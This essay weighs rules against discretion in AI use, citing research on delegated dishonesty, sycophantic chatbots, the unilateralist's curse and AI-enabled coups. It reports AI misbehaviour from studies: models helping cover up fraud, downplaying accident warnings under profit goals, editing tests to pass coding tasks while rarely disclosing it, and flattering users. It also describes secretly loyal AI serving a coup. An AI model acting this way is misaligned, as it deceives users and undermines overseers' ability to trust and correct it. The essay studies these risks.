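The explanation resembles what Max Bazerman and Ann Tenbrunsel, who study ethics in organisations, call *bounded ethicality*. Like bounded rationality, which limits how well people reason, it limits how well they notice the ethical side of what they are doing. A manager who thinks of a choice only as a business decision may do something he would condemn in anyone else, without feeling that he has compromised his standards. Köbis and colleagues cite a 2009 article that Bazerman co-wrote on the moral psychology of acting through other people.

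The two ideas differ over how much the person knows. On Bazerman and Tenbrunsel's account, the officer with the slider may not realise that she is taking money from people who qualify for it. On the moral-cost account, she may realise it and value the slider because it gives her an excuse. The experiments can't show which is more common. Köbis and colleagues asked participants about guilt and responsibility afterwards, but found no clear interpretation of the answers. The difference matters to an employer because ethics training might help an officer who hasn't noticed the problem, but probably won't help one who is glad of the excuse.

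Vagueness also can't fully explain the dishonesty. When participants had to write explicit rules, which left them no excuse, honesty still fell from 95 to 75 per cent. The researchers had not expected this. People writing in ordinary language could be as vague as they liked, yet only about a quarter asked for cheating, compared with about 85 per cent of those using the dial. Perhaps even a vague sentence feels more like a request than turning a dial does. Participants may also have taken the "maximize profit" setting as a sign that the researchers allowed cheating. If so, some of them were following what they took to be the rules, and the result partly reflects what designers appear to permit.

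People cheated through others long before AI. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* cites an experiment by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber in which people who had to share money through a human agent tended to choose agents who would give away the least. In a supplementary study by Köbis and colleagues, people who saw the past reports of several assistants preferred dishonest ones, whether human or machine. They were more willing to pick a completely dishonest machine than a completely dishonest person.

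Delegation doesn't always make people behave worse. The article that cites Hamman and colleagues reports, as its title indicates, that people cooperated more when they delegated to artificial agents in a collective risk dilemma. In this game, each member of a group must give something up to avoid a shared loss. Fixing a plan in advance might make it harder to back out when others seem to be giving less. The effect of delegation therefore probably depends on what the task tempts people to do.

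### Small stakes and old models

Participants could gain at most 25 cents by lying about the dice. Nobody risked a job or a fine, and in the dice experiments the lie had no obvious victim. Köbis and colleagues cite research in which the same task predicts fare-dodging, school misconduct and deceptive sales. That is good reason to think the task measures real dishonesty, but it doesn't show how much delegation would increase dishonesty when a promotion is at stake. A larger reward makes a lie more tempting and harder to excuse. All the participants were recruited online with the aim of matching the population of the United States, so the results may differ elsewhere.

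The language models are also old. Nobody appears to have published a direct replication in which people write instructions for both humans and current models to carry out. Several studies from 2026 test how newer models respond to questionable goals, but they can't show whether people now ask for more or less cheating.

In *I must delete the evidence* (2026), researchers told 16 models to protect a company's profits and then gave them instructions that would help to cover up fraud and violence. Twelve followed the criminal instructions in at least half of the experiments. The four that resisted were o3, GPT 5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5, although Claude Sonnet 3.5 complied with nearly every request to cheat at dice. A model may refuse to help with a serious crime and still go along with petty cheating, so good results on tests involving serious crimes are weak evidence that it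 would refuse to help someone pad their expenses.

*The Profit Alignment Problem* (So, 2026) describes an experiment with a close counterpart to the profit dial. Eight models reviewed documents from an invented manufacturer, each containing an ambiguous warning. In one document, workplace accidents had risen from one to two to four over three quarters, but the safety coordinator noted that the total was still too low to report to the regulator. In some trials, So added a paragraph to the system prompt telling the model that its main objective was to maximise profitability, and that it should raise serious risks but not escalate routine matters. With that paragraph, the share of responses that recommended telling the board fell from 74.4 to 60.5 per cent, and the share that dismissed the warning rose by 6.8 percentage points.

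Nobody had told the models to play down accidents. A manager who wrote that paragraph would hear less bad news without asking for it, much as participants with the dial got extra money without asking for a lie. The effect varied widely between models, though. Dismissiveness rose by over 15 points in o4-mini and Grok 3 Mini but did not change in Claude Haiku 4.5. The warnings were deliberately borderline, so some dismissals may have been correct.

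When So tested other objectives, "maximize growth" and "maximize efficiency" each raised dismissals by 9.7 points, but an objective about safety alone had almost no effect. Combining profit with safety raised dismissals by 6.4 points, just short of conventional statistical significance. An employer therefore can't assume that adding "and safety" to a profit goal will undo the profit goal's effect.

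A person who sets only a goal may also never find out how the machine met it. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) gave models coding tasks they could not complete honestly. Some cheated, for instance by editing the test meant to check their work. They clearly explained the conflict to the user in only 72 of 264 such episodes (27 per cent).

### Feeling responsible with only one option

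Someone who supervises an AI system can feel less responsible for what it does, just as someone who delegates to one can. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 people supervise a simulated delivery drone that ran into trouble ten times. Each time, the screen showed six possible actions, and participants had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. A simulated AI greyed out the actions it classed as unsafe, leaving some participants with all six choices and others with four, two or one. In the last round, every action led to a crash, so that everyone experienced a failure.

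Participants with only one available action felt less responsible for the crash than everyone else, and felt that they had caused it less and understood it less. Those with two, four or six actions did not differ significantly from one another. The help improved decisions only for the group with a single action, who had no real choice left to make. They could have rejected the help, but did so in only 22 of about 700 decisions.

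The participants who felt less responsible had hardly decided anything, so their reaction was reasonable. It is more puzzling that the other groups felt more responsible for the final crash, since nobody could have prevented it. People seem to judge their responsibility by how much choice they appear to have. An agency could exploit this by showing the officer a second button that she has no practical way to use, so that she feels responsible and takes the blame for decisions the system really made. Faas and colleagues warn against such "pseudo-choices". Their participants were not trained overseers and no real drone crashed, so the result is better evidence about how people assign responsibility than about how carefully a professional would work.

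### Flattering advice and admitting fault

After acting, people also ask AI whether they were right. Many models are *sycophantic*, meaning they agree with users or flatter them too readily. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, compared eleven models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often. They also gave the models 2,000 posts from an internet forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they are in the wrong. The forum had decided that all of these writers were in the wrong, but the models took the writer's side in 51 per cent of cases.

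Cheng and colleagues tested how flattering chatbots affect people in three experiments with 2,405 participants in total. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with either a flattering chatbot or a more critical one. Those who talked to the flattering chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and were half a point less willing to apologise, try to improve the situation or change their behaviour. The effects were larger in the other two experiments, which used imagined conflicts in which the forum had judged the person to be wrong.

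Flattery may work partly by drawing less attention to the other person. In a 2025 preprint of the research, Cheng and colleagues found that flattering replies mentioned the other person, and what that person might think, less often than critical replies did.

The experiments compare two kinds of advice, so they don't show how participants would have felt with no advice. Part of the difference may come from the critical chatbot making people humbler, rather than the flattering one making them surer of themselves. Participants said what they intended to do, but nobody checked whether they later apologised. In the real conflicts, some participants may have had nothing to apologise for.

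Simple warnings seem unlikely to solve the problem. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI, but the label made no significant difference to the effect. Dan Jurafsky, a co-author, told Stanford University (2026) that users already know models flatter them. Participants trusted the flattering replies more and were more willing to return for advice, which gives AI companies a commercial reason to keep their models agreeable.

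This evidence all concerns private quarrels, and nobody in the experiments had to account for a decision at work. But the officer could easily ask a chatbot whether she was right to refuse claim 31, and mention the high score but not the letter from the shelter. If the chatbot reassures her, she will be less inclined to reopen the file.

### Making people say what they want

The dice experiments suggest that operators should have to state what they want the system to do. The benefits agency could remove its "reduce spending" slider and require staff to write down the grounds on which the system may refuse a claim. An officer who wanted to target people unlikely to appeal would then have to type that in under her own name. Some officers would be too uncomfortable to do it, and the rest would leave a record. This rule could therefore help both with officers who haven't thought about what they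 are asking for and with those who would rather not say it. It will deter the second group only if somebody reads the record.

The agency shouldn't expect honesty to rise from 15 to 75 per cent, as the table might suggest. A quarter of participants cheated even when they had to write every rule, and nobody has tested the requirement in a real workplace. Writing six rules for a die is also much easier than writing rules for every kind of benefit claim, and people often use language models because they can't list every case in advance.

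Where staff do need to set a general goal, the agency could make them look at its consequences first. Before a new setting takes effect, the system might apply it to last year's claims and show how many of the people who won on appeal it would have refused. An officer who approves the setting after seeing that number can no longer say she didn't know its likely effect. This check is also untested, but it follows from Köbis and colleagues' advice to avoid designs that let people claim ignorance of how a machine will interpret their instructions.

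They also recommend that people always be able to do a task themselves, perhaps as the default. After trying each method, 74 per cent of participants in both the dice and the tax experiments said they would rather do similar work themselves in future, including most of those who had cheated. This safeguard takes little effort for ten die rolls, but it will take far more when an agency's staff have forty claims to decide before noon.

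## Does greater power call for stricter rules?

The argument for rules assumes that greater power makes each failure more harmful. A single lapse by someone using AI to design a virus or command an army could be disastrous, and the more people hold that power, the more likely one of them is to fail. These are good reasons for stricter rules where a single failure would do grave and lasting harm. But they apply equally to whoever writes the rules, who may end up with more power than anyone else.

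### One failure among many operators

Suppose 100 organisations use an AI system that could help someone make a biological weapon, and each has a 1 per cent chance of gravely misusing it over the next ten years. If those chances are independent, the probability that none of them does so is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37 per cent. The probability of at least one grave misuse is therefore 63 per cent. For $n$ operators who each have a chance $p$, it is

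$$P(\text{at least one})=1-(1-p)^n$$

The arrangement as a whole is unsafe even though each of these organisations is 99 per cent safe. A regulator could bring the total risk down to 5 per cent by making every operator about twenty times safer, or by cutting the number of operators from 100 to five. The second option is probably easier, but it leaves five organisations with a power that nobody else has.

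How much the 63 per cent matters depends on the harm. If 100 benefits offices each had a 1 per cent chance of choosing a bad cut-off score, on average one office would do so, and the agency could find the mistake, repay the claimants and warn the other offices. But a regulator can't wait for the first engineered epidemic to learn which safeguards were missing.

Real operators are also not fully independent. If all 100 relied on the same safeguard and it failed, many might misuse the system at once. This shared reliance would lower the chance of at least one misuse below 63 per cent but raise the chance of many at the same time.

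AI may itself increase the number of people who can do serious damage. *The Main Sources of AI Risk?*, a list of dangers that Wei Dai started, includes research tools that make weapons of mass destruction much cheaper to build. A rule-maker could then face a growing $n$ even if people became no worse.

### The unilateralist's curse

A group can also fail when every member is careful and means well. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes situations in which any one of several actors can take a step that affects everyone. The actor who most overrates the step tends to take it, so the group acts too often, a problem the paper calls the *unilateralist's curse*.

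One of their examples is the spread of rabbits in Australia. Many people could have introduced wild rabbits there, but it took only one. In 1859 a landowner called Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two, expecting them to do little harm, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. The curse can also apply to information. In the late 1970s probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and all kept it secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, pieced the mechanism together and published it because they thought nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War.

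Suppose five AI companies have equally capable models that are good at finding security flaws in software. Each company is deciding whether to publish its model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Defenders could use a published model to repair flaws, and attackers could use it to exploit them. Once one company publishes, anyone can copy the weights, so it no longer matters much that the other four held back.

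Suppose that publication is worth −1 on a scale where zero means no overall benefit or harm. The companies don't know this, so each makes its own estimate and publishes if the estimate is positive. Their errors are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A company therefore publishes only if it overrates publication by more than 1, which happens 16 per cent of the time. All five hold back only $0.84^5$, or 42 per cent, of the time, so at least one publishes 58 per cent of the time. With twenty companies, the figure is 97 per cent.

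Bostrom and colleagues give the general formula. If the true value $V$ is negative, $N$ is the number of actors and $F(x)$ is the probability that an actor's error is below $x$, then

$$P(\text{someone acts})=1-F(-V)^N$$

None of the five companies is selfish or biased towards publishing. The average of their estimates would usually be close to the truth, but the outcome depends on the highest one, which is usually too high. Auctions have the same problem, known as the winner's curse, because the bidder who most overrates an item tends to win it and pay too much.

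The curse also works in reverse when everyone has a veto. If publication is worth +1 and goes ahead only if all five companies agree, there is a 58 per cent chance that at least one underrates it enough to block it. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that some vetoes in the United Nations Security Council may be of this kind, though others reflect national interests. Requiring unanimous consent makes harmful actions much rarer but also blocks many good ones. It suits actions whose worst outcome is far worse than the loss from doing nothing.

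### Ways to lift the curse

Bostrom and colleagues propose a *principle of conformity*, under which people in such a situation should become less willing to act alone, until the group no longer acts too often or too rarely. They describe three ways to do this.

The companies could share their evidence and reasoning before anyone decides. This may resolve the disagreement, but it takes time, and sometimes the evidence is itself dangerous to share.

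If the companies can't talk to each other, each can correct its own estimate. A company that favours publishing should ask what it would think if it learned that the other four had considered the idea and decided against it. It should publish only when doing so looks clearly good. In a model where the true values of such actions are spread around zero with a standard deviation of 1, Bostrom and colleagues find that each actor should act only if its estimate is above 0.54 when there are two actors, or above 1 when there are four. The same method gives a threshold of about 1.13 for five.

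Companies can also keep their own opinion but leave the decision to a law, a custom or a vote. Bostrom and colleagues summarise this as "comply in action, defy in thought". Even a silly rule would help, such as letting the tallest person decide, because it stops the most optimistic person from deciding every time. Their assumptions make it possible to compare these methods for the five companies:

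| How the five companies decide | Chance of publishing if it is worth −1 | Chance of publishing if it is worth +1 |
|---|---|---|
| Each acts on its own estimate | 58% | Almost 100% |
| One company decides for all | 16% | 84% |
| Each waits for an estimate above 1.13 | 8% | 95% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 97% |
| They average their estimates | 1% | 99% |

A majority vote does nearly as well as averaging and needs only a yes or no from each company. But all these methods depend on every company complying. If one company votes but ignores the result and publishes whenever its own estimate is positive, the chance of a harmful publication rises from 3 to 17 per cent. Voluntary agreements are weak here because a single defector can undo most of the benefit, and the most optimistic company has the strongest reason to defect.

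Voluntary restraint has worked at least once. In 1974, a large group of American microbiologists agreed to pause research that combined DNA from different organisms. The pause held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975, where scientists broadly agreed on guidelines for continuing. National laws are easier to enforce, but Bostrom and colleagues warn that where the effects cross borders, relying on national law may only move the unilateralist's curse from individuals to countries, because the most optimistic country then allows what the others forbid.

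### When the group is wrong

Some of history's most admired people acted against the judgement of almost everyone around them. One example Bostrom and colleagues discuss is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the Vietnam War. Most of his colleagues with access to the papers presumably thought leaking them would be wrong. If he had imagined a vote among them and followed the result, he would not have leaked the papers.

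The essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* adds Harriet Tubman, who helped people escape slavery, and Ignaz Semmelweis, who urged doctors to wash their hands, among others. It mainly argues that people already face strong pressure to conform, from sources such as loyalty to friends, fear of punishment and the risk of losing a promotion, and that a principle of conformity would add to this pressure. The blog post *Is Instinctive Conformism an Actually Rational?* (2017) similarly suggests that people may already conform about as much as the curse requires, in which case deliberately conforming more would be too much.

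Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the mavericks who were right better than those who were wrong. They add that Ellsberg might have won a vote that included outsiders. They also accept that acting alone may have done more good than harm in the past, when deference to authority was often excessive, but argue that the curse still matters.

The objection is strongest where their model's assumptions fail. The model treats errors as independent, but members of a group often make the same mistake. If all five companies relied on one faulty risk assessment, a vote would go wrong 16 per cent of the time, as often as a single company would. One reader of the essay similarly argues that a majority of followers who take their opinions from the same guru may amount to one person's view. The model also assumes that everyone cares about the common good, but some of the people who could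 have leaked the Pentagon Papers had taken part in what the papers exposed.

Who gets a vote also matters. Bostrom and colleagues point out that a vote among those able to act leaves out anyone who thought the action so harmful that they never developed the ability to take it. A vote among AI companies would leave out people who decided not to build such models, as well as the public, who would bear most of the harm.

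A good rule can allow for some of this by treating disclosure of wrongdoing differently from the release of a dangerous capability. The companies' staff could have a protected right to tell an outside body that the risk assessment is wrong, but no right to publish the weights. Hospitals can also stop a new practice that turns out to be harmful, while nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have copied. The case for deferring to a group is therefore much stronger for irreversible actions than for most dissent.

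Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, narrows the problem further by arguing that many institutions already deal with it. In his example, a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug should pass it on even if a computer screening suggests possible side effects, because later testing exists to find them. Armstrong thinks the curse needs special attention where there is a small chance of an enormous disaster, where regulation is weak, and where a technology is new. He put future AI in all three groups, though not the AI of 2016. Laws such as the EU's AI Act have since been passed, so how well his description still fits depends on how well they work.

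### Is human nature suited to this much power?

The curse can cause disasters even when no one means harm, but many people worry more about those who do. In their 2012 book *Unfit for the Future*, the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argue that human moral psychology has fallen dangerously behind technology. They had set out much of the argument in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* (2011), a reply to criticisms by the philosopher John Harris.

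Persson and Savulescu argue that for most of human history, people lived in small groups and could affect only their immediate surroundings. Their moral feelings suited those conditions, so people care most about relatives, friends and the near future, and much less about strangers or statistics. Modern technology allows the same people to cause harm across the world and far into the future. Persson and Savulescu expected that many people, perhaps millions, would gain the power to destroy life on Earth this century, and they listed AI among the means.

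Persson and Savulescu also argue that it is easier to do great harm than equally great good. Almost any driver could kill several people today by steering into a crowd, but few drivers will ever have the chance to save that many. A person needs many things to stay alive, and a killer has to remove only one of them. Harris replies that a vaccine can save as many people as a disease would have killed. They answer that eradicating smallpox took a worldwide programme ten years, whereas someone with the virus could start an epidemic much faster.

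If harm is this easy, a tiny fraction of bad people is enough to cause a catastrophe. If a million people had the means to cause one, and each had a one-in-a-million chance of wanting to, the chance that at least one of them wanted to would again be 63 per cent. Persson and Savulescu doubt that education can reduce the risk fast enough, because they think morals have improved only slightly since Confucius and Socrates while technology has advanced enormously. They therefore call for research into *moral bioenhancement*, the use of drugs, genetic changes or other biological methods to strengthen people's altruism and sense of justice.

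No such treatment exists with sufficiently precise effects, and Persson and Savulescu admit that developing one may take too long. Even if a treatment worked, people who want to do harm would be unlikely to volunteer for it. The argument therefore leads towards compulsory treatment, and *The epidemiology of moral bioenhancement* describes a debate about this. Andersson (2014), in *Moral Enhancement Won’t Work*, objects that if people are as morally flawed as the argument's proponents claim, the designers of a compulsory programme will be flawed too.

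Andersson's objection would count against every attempt people make to improve themselves, including education and law. Owen Schaefer, a reader, replied with a good answer that the case for rules also depends on: people may judge well most of the time but occasionally fail catastrophically, and they can use their ordinary good judgement to plan for those failures.

Moral enhancement would also not prevent honest mistakes, which Persson and Savulescu accept are a separate problem. The five companies in the worked case already cared only about the common good, and they still published 58 per cent of the time. Stronger moral feelings could even make things worse when someone is wrong about the facts, because a company with an inflated estimate and a strong wish to help would be harder to stop.

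Other critics argue that societies already have better methods of moral improvement. Harris (2010), in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, argues that the only reliable methods for the foreseeable future are education, upbringing and general improvements in thinking. Buchanan and Powell, in *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, recommend improving the social institutions through which people form moral beliefs. They theorize that people become hostile to outsiders when they see signs of threat, and more inclusive when they are secure. Reducing disease, scarcity and violence would therefore achieve much of what enhancement is meant to achieve.

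In reply, *Moral Hard‐Wiring and Moral Enhancement* (Persson and Savulescu, 2017) distinguishes what societies declare from what they do. Rich democracies profess equal respect for everyone, yet only a few meet the United Nations target of giving 0.7 per cent of national income in aid. People also seem to keep favouring their own children however safe their society becomes. But Persson and Savulescu describe biological enhancement as only one tool among several, and perhaps not the most important, so the two sides disagree less than the title of Persson and Savulescu's book suggests.

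Persson and Savulescu say that laws and security measures discourage pilots, doctors and chefs, who are often responsible for hundreds of lives, from abusing that power. Their own examples suggest that institutions can do a lot to prevent abuse, and nobody had to improve pilots' moral psychology first. But airlines could learn from each crash, and an institution that controls a weapon capable of killing millions may not get a second attempt. I find the argument about human nature more convincing as a reason to write strict rules early than as a reason to wait for better people.

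### Safe systems and unsafe users

These arguments treat an operator's character as fixed, but using a powerful system might change it. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom considers a related danger with an *oracle*, an AI system that only answers questions. According to *Superintelligence 15*, a reading group's guide to the book, he warns that people might misuse an oracle even if it works exactly as intended. Its truthful answers could help the wrong person gain power over everyone else, and could also endanger or corrupt someone who began with good aims.

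Wei Dai calls weaknesses of this kind *human safety problems*. The wiki page *Human safety problem* quotes him comparing a human to "a really badly designed AI", full of security holes and safe only in the narrow range of situations where it has passed tests. AI systems often fail when conditions differ from those they learned in (*distributional shift*), and they can also fail on inputs designed to fool them (*adversarial examples*). In *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety*, Dai sees no reason to expect human values to hold up any better. Even an AI system that faithfully serves its users might therefore corrupt their values by accident.

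Suppose the benefits officer has been fair for twenty years. She has always had a manager, colleagues who would notice a strange decision, and a limit of forty claims a morning. If her government puts her in charge of a system that will carry out any instruction about every claimant in the country, her record is weak evidence of how she will behave. She may find that nobody contradicts her any more. Each convenient exception to the rules may make the next one seem more normal, even if the system never gives her bad advice.

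Dai argues by analogy, and no experiment has shown that a powerful, obedient AI system changes its operator's values. The closest evidence is research in which flattering chatbots made people surer that they were in the right, but it measured opinions about a single quarrel. The worry is still a modest reason to expand an operator's power in stages and to set its limits before the operator receives it. The officer, for example, is much more likely to agree to an outside audit while she still thinks she might need one.

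### Rules that bind leaders

People who write rules for operators often assume that whoever is in charge can be trusted to enforce them. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, examine the risk that this person uses AI to seize power. They focus on future systems that surpass the best human experts at tasks such as strategy, weapons development and cyberattacks. According to Forethought, the research organisation that published the report, the most likely plotters are leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials, and a coup could happen even in an established democracy.

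Davidson and his co-authors point out in the summary of *AI-enabled coups* that even dictators today rely on others to keep power. Soldiers have to fight for them and civil servants have to carry out their policies. Suppose a minister wants to cut off benefits in towns that voted for the opposition. She would now need hundreds of officers to refuse thousands of valid claims, and some would object, delay or call a journalist. An AI system could refuse the claims in an afternoon. In Köbis and colleagues' dice experiments, human assistants refused to cheat far more often than GPT-4 did, so replacing her staff with AI may remove an obstacle to the minister's plan.

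Davidson and colleagues identify three things that would make a coup easier. A leader could have an AI workforce loyal to him alone. Someone could build a hidden loyalty into an AI system, so that it seems to serve the public but obeys a plotter. Or a few people could have exclusive access to the most powerful systems. In *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power*, an interview with Robert Wiblin (2025), Davidson says plotters might then take power by turning an existing army against the government, building an AI-controlled force of their own, or winning an election and then using AI to dismantle checks on their power.

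To prevent this, Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI projects:

- make and enforce rules against misuse of their systems
- audit the systems for secret loyalties
- share access to the most capable ones with several stakeholders

They argue that governments should adopt principles for their own use of advanced AI, supervise frontier projects more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. If one company's model were secretly loyal to a plotter, having several providers would make it harder for that person to control all of those systems.

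Such rules bind a leader only if the leader can't suspend them. If the minister can privately rewrite the benefits system's instructions, a ban on refusing claims because of the claimant's town gives no protection. The ban is harder to evade if someone she can't dismiss must approve any change and an auditor who doesn't report to her can read the instructions. These checks also partly make up for what the agency loses when officers no longer see each refusal.

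Leaders may also have a selfish reason to accept limits. One commenter on *AI-enabled coups* at the forum LessWrong argues that a plotter would have to rely on AI systems to seize power, and trust them, because people couldn't easily control them. If those systems had aims of their own, they could then take power for themselves.

All this is a forecast about systems more capable than people in crucial fields, so there is no record of AI-enabled coups to estimate the risk from. But a government could remove human obstacles to a coup without such advanced systems, by automating ordinary paperwork in one agency after another.

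### Power for the people who write the rules

Strict rules reduce the number of people who can do great harm, but someone has to decide who those people are. If a regulator allows only five of the 100 organisations to use a dangerous system, the chance of a grave misuse falls from 63 to about 5 per cent. But those five gain an advantage over everyone else, and the regulator gains influence over the five. Davidson and colleagues would count this as exclusive access, one of their three causes of coups.

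Suppose instead that all 100 organisations keep the system, but a single authority writes every safeguard. It has a 1 per cent chance of a grave mistake, which would cause all 100 to fail. The average number of failures is one, the same as when each organisation had its own independent 1 per cent risk. The difference lies in how the failures arrive:

| | 100 independent operators | One authority over all 100 |
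|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one failure | 63% | 1% |
| Average number of failures | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of ten or more failures | Less than one in a million | 1% |

The single authority is far safer if one failure would be a catastrophe, as seems to be the case with engineered viruses. Independent operators are safer if a country could recover from one failure but not from ten at once. That may be true of control over a country's courts, police and benefits offices, because people wronged by one office can usually still appeal to another.

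The authority might also misuse its position deliberately. Robert Sparrow's *Better living through chemistry*, a critique of moral bioenhancement, draws on the idea that freedom means not being under another person's power. On that view, people can be unfree even if a controller would intervene only when they chose to act immorally, because they depend on the controller's judgement. Sparrow also thinks people would be much more likely to misuse behaviour-shaping technology than to use it well. A public rule that courts can review gives the people who write it less arbitrary power than a drug would, but a rule that only they can interpret gives them nearly as much.

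Greater openness would spread power more widely. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom judges that the short-term effects of openness are mostly good for society, but that the medium- and long-term effects are much harder to assess. Publishing a dangerous model's weights is an extreme form of openness because it gives everyone the power to act alone.

Sharing control does not have to mean giving more people that power. In the earlier example, the chance of a harmful step is 58 per cent when five organisations each hold a copy of a dangerous system, but 3 per cent when a majority of the five must agree before anyone acts. A country could require a majority for the most dangerous uses, let many more people inspect the decisions, and leave ordinary uses open to anyone. Some of the five should be independent of the government and the AI companies, because a vote among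 allies would not protect anyone from a mistake or plot that the allies shared.

The people who write these rules should have to follow them too. A law that bans companies from using AI for mass surveillance, but exempts the ministry that drafted it, would leave the ministry as the only possible abuser, with no rival able to notice the abuse.

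## When does a fixed rule do better than a person's discretion?

A fixed rule usually does better when missing a harmful use is many times worse than blocking a harmless one, and when the people deciding are hurried, tempted or poorly trained. Discretion does better when the possible harm is mild and the people deciding are good at recognising it. Both lead to mistakes, so the choice depends on how many harmful uses each would miss, how many harmless ones each would block, and how serious each kind of mistake is.

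### What it costs to write and apply a rule

Suppose a benefits agency lets staff paste claimants' files into an outside chatbot to get a summary. If the files leaked, most claimants would come to no harm, but a violent former partner might find a woman who had contact with a shelter. The agency could set a standard, telling staff not to paste in anything that might endanger a claimant, or a rule, forbidding them to paste in any file that records a change of address in the past year.

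The rule forbids too much, because a student who has moved to a cheaper flat is in no danger. It also forbids too little, because someone hiding at her sister's house may never have reported a new address. Lawyers call these faults *overinclusiveness* and *underinclusiveness*. An officer who understands why the rule exists could avoid both, if she has time to think.

Rules take more work to write than standards but less to apply, as Kaplow points out, so a rule is more worthwhile the more often it is used. Suppose the agency needs 200 hours to write the rule, since it has to study old files and consult shelters, but only 5 hours to write the standard. An officer needs one minute to look for a change of address and five minutes to think about who might be in danger. The rule saves four minutes a file, so it makes up the extra 195 hours after 2,925 files. Fifty officers who each handle forty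 files a day would reach that number on the second morning. For a use of AI that comes up twice a year, the agency would do better to state its aim and let an officer judge each case.

Kaplow also argues that people are more likely to follow a rule if they can easily find out what it requires before they act. An officer can check for a change of address in advance, but she may not learn what "endanger" covers until a judge rules on it after a leak. Kaplow treats the amount of detail as a separate question. The agency could exempt students and people who moved for work, which would make the rule more accurate but slower to write and apply. With enough exemptions, checking the rule would take as long as thinking about the danger.

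This comparison assumes that people respond to the law much as economic theory predicts. *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form* (Korobkin, 2000) relaxes that assumption and adds evidence about how people actually behave. This matters because an officer who wants to go home may sincerely persuade herself that a file "probably won't endanger anyone", and after a leak she can argue that this was a reasonable reading of the standard. She would find it much harder to persuade herself that a file contains no change of address when one is recorded there.

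### Counting the mistakes

Let $h$ be the share of files that would do harm if staff pasted them in. Officers who use their discretion let through a fraction $a$ of these harmful uses and block a fraction $b$ of the harmless ones. Under the rule, the fractions are $a'$ and $b'$. Each harmful use that gets through costs $H$, and each harmless use that staff have to give up costs $B$. The average cost per file is

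$$C_{\text{discretion}}=haH+(1-h)bB,\qquad C_{\text{rule}}=ha'H+(1-h)b'B$$

so the rule is better when

$$h(a-a')H>(1-h)(b'-b)B$$

The left side is the harm that the rule prevents and discretion would not. The right side is the cost of the extra harmless uses that the rule blocks. To see how this works, take some invented figures: 5 per cent of files are dangerous, discretion lets through 20 per cent of those and blocks 5 per cent of the rest, and the rule lets through 2 per cent and blocks 30 per cent. In 2,000 files, this gives:

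| | Discretion | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful uses let through, out of 100 | 20 | 2 |
| Harmless uses blocked, out of 1,900 | 95 | 570 |

The rule stops 18 more harmful uses but blocks 475 more harmless ones, so it is better only if the harm from a harmful use ($H$) is more than about 26 times the harm from blocking a harmless one ($B$). If blocking a harmless use adds fifteen minutes of reading, a harmful use must do more damage than six and a half hours of lost work for the rule to be better. Leading a violent man to someone's door is worse than that. If the only danger were a clumsy summary that took an hour to correct, the agency should leave the decision to its officers.

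The answer depends heavily on the share of dangerous files. If 1 per cent are dangerous, $H$ has to be about 138 times $B$ for the rule to do better. If 20 per cent are, six times is enough. The agency could therefore apply its rule only to claimants who have reported violence, among whom dangerous files are common, and leave the other files to discretion.

The model doesn't account for people who study the rule to get around it. An officer who wants to pass on a claimant's details can look for files without a recent change of address, and the rule will then miss more than 2 per cent of harmful uses. The model also assumes the error rates are known, but an agency choosing between a rule and discretion usually doesn't know them. The agency could estimate them by having a specialist reread a random sample of files.

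### Expert judgement against formulas

For decades, psychologists have compared people's error rates with those of fixed procedures. Paul Meehl's *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) reviewed about twenty studies of questions such as whether a parolee would stay out of jail. Each study compared an expert who weighed the facts informally with a formula that combined them in a fixed way, and the formula did at least as well every time.

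Later studies mostly had the same result. In a 1996 preface, quoted in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl cites an analysis of 136 studies from many fields. Experts predicted better than the formula in no more than 5 per cent of them. Many of the other comparisons were about even, but in such cases the formula is usually cheaper than the expert.

The experts did no better when they had extra information, such as an interview with the person. Robyn Dawes and Bernard Corrigan found in 1974 that even formulas with randomly chosen weights could do better than experts, as long as each fact counted in the right direction. This suggests that much of a formula's advantage comes from consistency. The officer may treat three changes of address as alarming on Monday and ordinary on Thursday, but a formula gives them the same weight both days.

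The research supports rules for AI use only indirectly. Researchers could check the formulas' predictions against what happened, but a committee that writes a rule about chatbots often has no such record. The research also doesn't settle how much harm to claimants is acceptable to save a given amount of time. And because an AI system's score is itself the output of a kind of formula, the same evidence could justify accepting the score and removing the officer's discretion to overrule it.

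Meehl allowed one important exception. Suppose a formula gives a 90 per cent chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, and then his doctor reports that he has just broken his leg. Anyone sensible would drop the prediction. The formula leaves out broken legs because they are too rare to have affected the data, but in this case the broken leg is decisive. The shelter's letter in claim 31 is the same kind of fact.

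People who can overrule a formula tend to see exceptions where there are none. Suppose a formula gets 900 of 1,000 claims right, and in 20 of the 100 it gets wrong there is a decisive fact it didn't use. An officer who reverses only those 20 decisions raises the total to 920. If she also reverses 50 others that merely seem special to her, and the formula was right on 46 of them, the total drops to 878, leaving claimants worse off than if she had never been allowed to overrule it. Dawes, Meehl and David Faust concluded in 1989 that clinicians tend to find too many exceptions.

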